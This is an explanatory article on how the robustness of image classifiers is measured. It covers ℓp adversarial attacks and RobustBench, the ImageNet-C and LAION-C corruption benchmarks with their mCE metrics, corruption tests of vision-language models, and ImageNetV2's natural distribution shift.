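# Testing vision networks for robustness: distribution shift, noise, spatial distortion and physical attacks

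## What a robustness score measures and which conditions it leaves out

Robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep giving correct answers when its input images change. The changes can come from conditions such as fog, a dirty lens or an odd camera angle, or from a person trying to make the network fail. Researchers usually report robustness as a percentage, most often from one kind of test, in which a program alters the pixel values of test images by small amounts within a fixed limit. The test is exact, and a network with ordinary training fails it almost completely, but it doesn't directly measure how well a network handles fog, dirty lenses or odd camera angles.

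### How researchers score an image classifier

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The network converts these into a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. Researchers train the network on one set of labelled pictures, then measure its clean accuracy, which is the share of pictures in a second, held-back set that it labels correctly. In the figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The training and held-back pictures come from the same source, so clean accuracy describes performance on in-distribution images only.

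An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. For virtually any picture that a network labels correctly, an attacker can find a change that a person would hardly notice and that flips the label, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, explain in their review of the field. Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, f for the network and δ (delta) for the change. The attacker wants a δ such that

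f(x + δ) ≠ y, while ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

The second condition keeps the change small. ‖δ‖p is the ℓp norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on it. The norm has the formula

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_D|^p)^(1/p),

where δ₁ to δ_D are the changes to the D individual numbers in the picture. With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without end, the largest term swamps all the others, and the ℓ∞ norm is simply the largest change to any one number.

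On CIFAR-10 the usual limits are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. An image file stores 256 brightness levels, so the ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change every value by about 2.3 levels, or change only one value by half the brightness range.

Adversarial accuracy is then the share of the N test pictures on which no permitted change succeeds:

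adversarial accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min { 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ] : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε }.

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as wrong if even one δ fools the network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call this quantity robust accuracy and point out that nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run attacks and count the pictures the network still gets right. An attack may miss a δ that would fool the network, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true value.

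Most attacks work with gradients. When engineers train a network, they adjust its internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker with a copy of the network holds the weights still and computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

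x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and brings the total change back to the limit whenever it goes over. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a network's robustness, and a weak attack can set that bound far too high. Many published defences blocked one particular attack, often by making the gradients useless, without making the network any harder to fool with other attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable networks, aims to track "the real progress in adversarial robustness" by testing every network with the same attack.

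That attack is AutoAttack, which runs four methods in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a wrong class. The last, Square Attack, is a random search that needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and colleagues admit only networks that this procedure can measure reliably. A network must have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while it classifies.

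A weak evaluation can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. One defence had a reported adversarial accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of once. Such corrections are common. According to Talluri's summary in *Auto-ART* (2026), the study that introduced AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defences and obtained a lower accuracy than reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

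In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had an ℓ∞ adversarial accuracy of 73.71%. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues presented in 2018 had 44.04%, and a network with ordinary training had 0.0%, although it labels 94.78% of clean images correctly. RobustBench ranks each network by the lowest adversarial accuracy anyone has obtained for it. The second-ranked network, which uses an add-on called MeanSparse, scores higher than the leader under AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, but an attack designed around the add-on reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

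The table gives the leading network on each of four ℓp leaderboards in spring 2026. The number of networks and the mean for each leaderboard come from Bunzel, who used only AutoAttack results. CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 and has 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Leader, clean accuracy | Leader, adversarial accuracy | Networks on the board | Mean adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
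| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 98 | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 20 | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 38 | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 30 | 46.69% |

Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest network on the leaderboards dates from 2024. Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy the defended networks lose. Their clean accuracy is on average between 3.5 and 17.5 points lower, depending on the leaderboard, than that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or the nearest available design. The loss is smallest under the ℓ2 limit and largest on CIFAR-100.

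### The case for the ℓp test

There are strong reasons to use this test. Laboratories can measure exactly whether a pixel value has moved by more than 8/255, while they may disagree about what counts as realistic rain. Researchers also chose the limits so that the correct label should stay the same, which means that a network makes an error if it changes a correct answer.

A robustness score measures accuracy in the worst case. The attacker knows the whole network, and an image counts as a failure if any attack on it succeeds, so a good score is hard to get by luck or by choosing convenient test images. Other people can also repeat the test, because AutoAttack needs no tuning. The RobustBench maintainers run it themselves rather than rely on the results a defense's developers report.

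A network that labels a picture correctly for every perturbation δ within the limit also labels it correctly under any random noise within that limit. Accuracy under such noise therefore cannot fall below the true adversarial accuracy. This guarantee does not cover heavier noise, which changes pixel values by 30 or 50 levels.

Croce and colleagues found that, among the CIFAR-10 networks in their library, those with higher adversarial accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted and newly collected images. But they call ℓp robustness "necessary but not sufficient", keep separate leaderboards for corruptions, and warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in a real deployment.

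Even among small digital changes, a network's score under one norm is a poor guide to its score under others. Talluri describes an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Some networks' average accuracy across the attacks looked respectable, but accuracy under each network's worst attack was below random guessing.

### Four missing conditions, by chance or by intent

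Four kinds of change fall largely outside an ℓp test.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In a semantic shift, the new images belong to classes that were absent from training. In a covariate shift, the classes are the same but the images come from a different domain, such as rainy scenes for a network trained on sunny ones.

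A corruption is image degradation that no attacker chose, such as sensor noise, blur, pixelation, fog or compression. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply these effects to existing test images by computer. The distinction between corruption and distribution shift is loose, and Croce and colleagues treat corruption as one kind of shift.

Spatial distortion changes an image's geometry, for example through rotation, translation, scaling, warping or a new viewpoint. An ℓp norm measures these changes poorly because it compares pixels position by position. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes every value along a sharp black-and-white edge by 255 levels, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 limit, though a person would see the same picture.

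A physical attack alters the scene or the sensor and reaches the network through a real camera. The best-known example is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed on or near an object. Its maker can use any colours within the patch, which breaks the ℓ∞ limit on how much each pixel may change, but can't control the distance, the lighting or the exact pixel values that the camera records.

Researchers measure robustness to corruptions and distribution shifts by averaging over many images, because nobody selects conditions such as fog to suit a particular network's weaknesses. An attacker studies the network, or at least its outputs, and keeps whatever works, so the sensible measure of an attack is the worst result the attacker can cause. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that random noise is statistically independent of the image and the network, while an attacker uses both to compute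 an adversarial perturbation. Most networks keep their answer until random noise becomes very strong, yet fail under a tiny adversarial perturbation.

Spatial distortion can be accidental or adversarial. A passing lorry may knock a roadside camera out of line, or an attacker may search for an angle that changes the predicted label. Conditions can also combine, and a later benchmark, OODRobustBench, measures accuracy under attack on images that have already shifted. An accuracy of 80% in random fog is an average over chance conditions, whereas 80% under attack is the share of images the network still classifies correctly after a search for errors, so the average of the two has no clear meaning.

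### What the Gupta and Passerone survey found

A survey that Gupta and Passerone published in August 2025 gives some evidence of how often people who design defences test for these conditions. It covers visual foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on huge image collections and then reuse for many tasks. It includes a table of defences with the attacks or data used to score each one.

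In 15 of the table's 21 rows, the only robustness tests are digital ℓp attacks such as FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. These 15 include every row on certified defences (methods that prove a network correct within a limit) and every row on distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. Three more rows cover other conditions: AdvBN, a form of adversarial training, was scored on corrupted, sketched and restyled versions of ImageNet; a row on denoising includes real noisy photographs; and a row on random input transformations includes a spatial attack. The remaining three rows use synthetic images or ordinary task datasets. None of the 21 rows includes a physical attack.

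Gupta and Passerone conclude that current defences "predominantly focus on a limited range of attacks" and take too little account of natural variation. They want future research to prioritise datasets that contain distribution shifts, noisy and spatially distorted images, other realistic corruptions and physical attacks.

The table is a selection, though, so it cannot support a precise estimate for the whole field. The survey also mentions certified training against geometric transformations, which has no separate row in the table. Still, the broad pattern fits the RobustBench team's explanation that it started with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits because researchers study those settings most.

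The survey's own experiments are much weaker support for its recommendation. Gupta and Passerone tested ConvNeXt-L, a large image classifier, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. FGSM lowered its accuracy from 100% to 89.4%, and PGD lowered it to 8.4%. Distinguishing ten classes is easy, and the ℓ∞ limit was 0.1, more than six times the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Both are also ℓp attacks, the kind of test that the survey finds over-represented. For the missing conditions, the survey offers only individual pictures on which several well-known networks change their predictions, with no failure rates. The experiment is still useful for showing how much a score can depend on the choice of attack, which changed accuracy by 81 percentage points on the same network at the same limit.

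### When a correct score misleads

An ℓp score can be correct, but readers will overestimate the network's robustness if they assume the score also covers conditions in which the network does worse. The invented figures below illustrate this for one imaginary network with a clean accuracy of 94%.

| Condition (invented figures) | Chosen by an opponent? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack, limit 8/255 | Yes | 70% |
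| Fog, noise and blur, average | No | 82% |
| New photographs of the same classes | No | 86% |
| Random rotation up to 30 degrees | No | 58% |
| Printed patch seen through a camera | Yes | 35% |

A developer who publishes only the top row reports a true number, but a buyer can't tell from it which disturbances the network handles well. A buyer who takes it to mean that the network withstands seven in ten disturbances of any kind will find that it does better than expected on new photographs and much worse on rotation and patches.

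Real networks can behave this way. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with simulated fog at the highest of five severity levels, and reported the results in the notes to their RobustBench software. The "adversarial accuracy" column comes from their leaderboard.

| Network | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 74.4% |
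| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.53% | 31.1% |

All three defended networks did worse in fog than under a strong digital attack, and much worse in fog than the undefended network. Heavy fog changes pixel values by far more than eight levels, so the guarantee against small noise does not apply. But this result covers only one corruption at its highest severity, and Croce and colleagues say that adversarial training helps on average across corruption types. On their CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard, one network with ℓ∞ adversarial training averages 82.82%, against 73.46% for the ordinary network.

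## Noise, blur and weather: ImageNet-C and LAION-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the family of test sets from which RobustBench takes its simulated fog. The best known, ImageNet-C, became the standard test of how well image classifiers handle noise, blur and bad weather. Many networks now learn from huge collections of web pictures that already include fog, blur and compression damage, so a high score on ImageNet-C may no longer show that a network can handle something new. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an alternative built from distortions that hardly ever occur on the web.

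### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They wrote programs to simulate 15 kinds of damage and applied each kind to every image at five levels of severity, producing 75 damaged copies per image, or 3.75 million in all.

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light particles, bit errors |
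| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, local stretching, enlarged small images, file compression |

The programs vary the damage from picture to picture where possible, so each image gets its own fog cloud. The damage can range from negligible to severe enough to nearly destroy the picture. A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, measures whether predictions change across sequences of slightly altered frames.

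Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on the 15 test corruptions, and ask them to say so if they do, because a network trained on them can score well and still fail on others. Developers may train on other distortions, and can validate their networks on four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation. The rule is easy to follow with a curated training set like ImageNet, and much harder when the training set is a large part of the web.

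### Computing mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach in computer vision, gets 56.5% of pictures wrong under changed brightness and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. Write E(f, s, c) for the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

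CE(f, c) = 100 · Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can lower its mCE simply by making fewer mistakes on all pictures, damaged or not. The second measure subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

relative CE(f, c) = 100 · Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

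Relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

Take Gaussian noise. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet gets 88.6% of the pictures wrong. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, gets about 70.9% wrong, working back from its published score. Their errors on clean images are 43.5% and 23.9%. So for ResNet-50

CE = 100 · 70.9 / 88.6 = 80,

relative CE = 100 · (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 100 · 47.0 / 45.1 = 104.

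ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise lowers its accuracy by 47 percentage points, compared with 45 for AlexNet.

Relative CE can look alarmingly high when a corruption adds little to AlexNet's error. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points and ResNet-50's by about 23, which gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 132. ResNet-50 still labels about 53% of the compressed pictures correctly, compared with 39% for AlexNet, so it is the better choice for compressed pictures despite its relative CE.

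### Little relative progress from AlexNet to ResNet

The two measures gave very different accounts of the progress that computer vision had made since 2012.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
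| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. The published scores convert to average error rates across all 15 corruptions of about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50. These are roughly 35 and 37 points higher than the networks' error rates on clean images, which explains the slight rise in relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images.

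The conclusion is specific to that line of networks. In the same experiments, DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a clearly lower relative mCE, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 lost a fifth less accuracy than AlexNet by this measure. ResNet-50's mCE also fell from 76.7 to 69.3 when ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of paintings were added to its training set to make it rely less on texture.

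### Adversarial training on corrupted images

Adversarial training had a mixed record on these tests in 2019. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a geometric reason to expect that it would help against noise. Suppose that the boundary between a network's right and wrong answers is flat near a given picture. If the network is wrong on a share μ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest wrong answer lies at the ℓ2 distance

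d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For an error rate of 1% that number is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 picture much further, typically by 0.1 · √3072 = 5.54, because it changes 3,072 numbers at once. A network that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred should therefore have an adversarial example about 24 times closer than the noisy copies.

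Real boundaries are curved, but Ford and colleagues found adversarial examples at roughly the distances the formula predicts. A defence that pushes the nearest errors further away should also reduce mistakes on noisy images, and on CIFAR-10 it did. An adversarially trained network did better than an ordinary one on average across the corruptions, and so did a network trained on images with added Gaussian noise. Adversarial training helped more than noise training did with blur, but less with noise.

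Both methods lowered accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% of the images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues leave the cause open. One plausible explanation is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences. Croce and colleagues later reported results for heavy fog that follow the same pattern.

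Ford and colleagues also found a problem with the ImageNet-C files. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so each noisy picture also has some compression damage. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise got 57% right at the highest noise severity when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but 10% on the downloaded files, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Noise training raised average accuracy across severities of Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. Scores from different laboratories are therefore comparable only if they used the same version of the data.

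The corruption test is also a quick way to check defences against attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression, denoising and random resizing of the input. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, which a developer could have found out in minutes without designing a new attack.

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, found that defences did worse overall than ordinary training on corrupted images from MNIST, a dataset of small black-and-white handwritten digits. They chose 15 corruptions from a pool of 31, including fog, blur, rotation, a stripe of inverted pixels and superimposed zigzags. A simple network with ordinary training averaged 91.2% accuracy. Three adversarially trained networks averaged between 78.9% and 81.1%, and two defences based on unusual network designs averaged 77.6% and 82.5%.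 (These averages include the clean images as a sixteenth condition, which raises them all slightly.) Under changed brightness, the ordinary network got 97.3% right and one of the adversarially trained networks got 10.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

Mu and Gilmer point to an earlier explanation, that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and an adversarially trained network can learn to round every pixel to one or the other. Rounding removes any small perturbation, so the network does very well on the ℓ∞ test. But a general rise in brightness can push dark pixels over the rounding threshold, and rounding then does harm. However, the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary network when Mu and Gilmer replaced each digit with a drawing of its edges, getting 80% to 83% right compared with 67%.

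The effect of adversarial training on corruptions therefore depends on the dataset and the type of corruption, so developers need to test a network under the specific conditions it will face, such as fog.

### Fog that thickens with distance and snow that builds up

ImageNet-C's fog takes no account of how far away things are. A tree on the horizon and a car ten metres away can disappear to the same degree, which real fog doesn't do. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20 corruptions, most of which follow the geometry of the scene. For fog they use the standard optical formula

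I = R · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d).

Here R is the brightness of a point on a clear day, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance from the camera, β sets the thickness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera records. Where β · d equals 1, 37% of the object's own light gets through the fog, and at three times that distance 5% does. The same approach gives motion blur that is stronger for nearby objects, and shadows that fall in the correct places.

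ImageNet photographs don't include depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used another network to estimate depth. In a separate test on scenes with known depth, a model's errors under three corruptions made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors under the same corruptions made with true depth.

The added realism changed how two well-known training methods compare. ANT trains on noise chosen to be hard for the network, while AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each picture. ANT has the better mCE on ImageNet-C, but the two perform about equally on the 3D version. ANT may lead on ImageNet-C because many of the corruptions there resemble its training noise.

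In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used image generators to make changes that are hard to compute by formula. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained small add-ons to Stable Diffusion, which creates pictures from text descriptions. Each add-on introduces a change gradually. Turning up the snow add-on, for example, takes a picture from light snowfall to an object buried in snow. The benchmark has 14 such changes, six of them weather or airborne dust and eight of them styles such as cartoons and tattoos.

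Researchers can use a gradual scale to find each network's failure point, the smallest amount of change that makes it get a picture wrong. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on the amount of change. When pictures turned gradually into paintings, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the networks it was compared with at low levels and more at high ones. An average over all levels hides this change in ranking, and a buyer who expects only light snow may be better off with a network that ranks lower overall.

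A generator used to change the weather in a picture may also change the object. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out pictures that no longer showed the right class, and a user study found that 1% of the remaining pictures still had this problem. Even so, they caution that a network's failures can't always be blamed on the intended change alone.

### Why Li and colleagues replaced the corruptions

Li and colleagues have a different objection to ImageNet-C. They compare it with LAION, an open collection of captioned pictures from the web that many large vision networks train on. They offer three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for such networks.

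They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures that resemble the test images. They also found that strong networks bunch together near the top of ImageNet-C while their scores on LAION-C remain far apart. And they measured the distance between collections with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the features that a network extracts from two sets of pictures:

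FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

The m terms are the average features of the two sets, the C terms describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is zero when these statistics are identical. The FID between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40, and the FID between LAION and LAION-C was about 70.

LAION-C's difficulty alone is weak evidence that its distortions are novel, because a badly damaged image is hard to classify even when the type of distortion is familiar. The search results and the FID are stronger evidence, but neither measures how much a network has learned from the damaged images in its training set.

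The six distortions are meant to be strange:

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colour channels |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars |
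| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid |

Li and colleagues applied LAION-C's six distortions at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet pictures, producing 131,040 test images. They merged ImageNet's fine-grained classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. At the highest intensity, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer should score no better than guessing, which is 6.25% accuracy.

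To check that the distorted pictures could still be recognised, the LAION-C team trained one large network on more than 336,000 pictures distorted in the same ways. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The pictures therefore still contain usable information, even if a person would struggle to see it.

### Networks against people on LAION-C

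Li and colleagues tested 58 vision networks on the full dataset and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on part of it. For the human comparison, 19 students sat in a darkened cabin, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student judged 600 pictures, making 11,400 trials, and earned bonuses for high accuracy. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six students judged each distortion.

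| Distortion | Best network | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

The best single network, a very large vision transformer from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% accuracy over the six distortions. The best human participants averaged 55.2%, and participants overall averaged 47.0%. GPT-4o reached 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had done far better than networks on unfamiliar distortions, and Li and colleagues call the reversal a paradigm shift.

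The networks' lead over people comes almost entirely from the last three distortions in the table. On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best networks and the best people perform about equally well. Shapes and stickers hide 62% to 93% of the object, depending on the intensity, and some networks probably classify the image from what remains of the background, such as water around a boat. This is legitimate, but it would fail for a boat on a trailer.

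Networks and people also make mistakes on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each gets 60% right, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. The values of κ reached only about 0.4, which in this example means agreement on 71% of pictures. A person checking a network's output may therefore find many of its errors surprising, even if the network is the more accurate of the two.

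LAION-C mostly preserves the ImageNet-C rankings. Among 40 networks that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of networks rank in the same order on both.

### Known bad conditions and unseen ones

A high score for recognising cars in fog is useful to a company whose cars will drive in fog, even if the network's training pictures included fog. The network ought to have trained on fog, and testing it on new foggy pictures measures what the company needs to know. The score misleads only when somebody uses it to predict performance in a condition that the training data lacked.

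Mu and Gilmer's results on digits show how much a network's accuracy can differ between corruptions it has trained on and ones it hasn't. When they trained the simple network on all 31 corruptions in their pool, its accuracy on them averaged 98.0%. When they left one corruption out of training at a time and tested on that one, accuracy averaged 91.7%, barely above the 90.4% of a network trained only on clean digits. Training on the other corruptions raised accuracy on shifted digits from 56.3% to 87.4%, but lowered it on digits with an inverted stripe from 91.5% to 75.4%.

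ImageNet-C is still useful for testing known conditions, but it has two limitations. First, its weather is simulated, so depth-aware fog and real photographs would help. Second, mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the world. Two networks with the same mCE can differ widely in fog, and in a harbour with frequent fog and no snow, the fog score matters far more than the average.

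LAION-C tests how networks handle unfamiliar distortions, so it loses its purpose once developers train on them. Such training produces large gains, and Li and colleagues ask that nobody use the dataset for training except for analysis. LAION-C is also only a proxy, and nobody has shown that a network that copes with stickers and checkerboards will cope with mud on a lens, or even with new photographs of familiar things. It seems reasonable to treat a good score as some evidence of general ability, but as much weaker evidence of how a network will handle any particular unfamiliar condition.

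### Vision-language models in 2026

Researchers have adapted corruption tests to newer systems that answer questions about pictures in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models with openly available weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters. The pictures were altered in 49 ways, most at three severities, for 133 settings in all. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two existing tests. One of these, MMBench, depends heavily on the picture, and accuracy falls by 46.7 points on average without it.

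Saxena and colleagues found that how damaged an image looks to a person poorly predicts how much a model's accuracy will fall. On MMBench, the strongest darkening lowered the accuracy of nine of the models by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Frosted-glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high severity. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. The most harmful alteration was upsampling, a change of resolution, which lowered one model's accuracy by 33.9 points at its strongest setting.

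To show how much of a picture's value such damage destroys, they divide the loss by the benefit of having a picture at all:

RCE = 100 · (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture).

Strong upsampling has an RCE of 65.6% on MMBench, so about two thirds of the benefit is gone.

These results only partly fit Li and colleagues' argument. The models tolerate darkness and compression, which are common on the web, and do badly with upside-down pictures, which are rare. But upsampling did the most harm, even though enlarged low-resolution pictures are also common on the web. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is the way these models cut a picture into small square patches. Darkening leaves the arrangement inside each patch intact, while resampling and glass blur disturb it. They have not tested this explanation directly.

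They also report mCE, with a different reference model for each question set. Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE of 62.9 on MMBench is close to ResNeXt-101's 62.2 on ImageNet-C, but the two figures aren't comparable. The first measures errors in answering questions relative to those of Gemma 3, a 2025 model, while the second measures classification errors relative to AlexNet's.

Ordinary noise has become a minor problem for at least one much newer model, GLM-5.3, a large language model with an added vision component. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026) reports no measurable loss of accuracy under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10. In one test, accuracy fell by 5.6 points at 0.25, 9.4 points at 0.50 and about 20 points at 1.0.

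*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 14 corruptions across seven question sets, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. In the years between AlexNet and ResNet, by contrast, gains on clean images accounted for most of the gains on corrupted ones.

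## New photographs of the same classes: the 204-model ImageNet study

Corruption benchmarks alter existing pictures. In use, a network receives new pictures, with different objects, rooms and photographers, and nobody can write those differences as a formula. Researchers test how networks handle them by collecting new photographs of the classes the networks were trained on. They call this a natural distribution shift, as opposed to the synthetic shifts that a program creates. In 2020 a comparison of 204 ImageNet networks found that scores on corruptions and digital attacks poorly predicted accuracy on most sets of new photographs, with exceptions for video frames and drawings.

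### ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original collection

ImageNet's makers found candidate pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select those that showed each class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated this process as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave workers a similar task, showing them 48 candidates at a time. At least ten workers judged each picture. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

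Accuracy fell for every network, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Network | Original pictures | ImageNetV2 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best in 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

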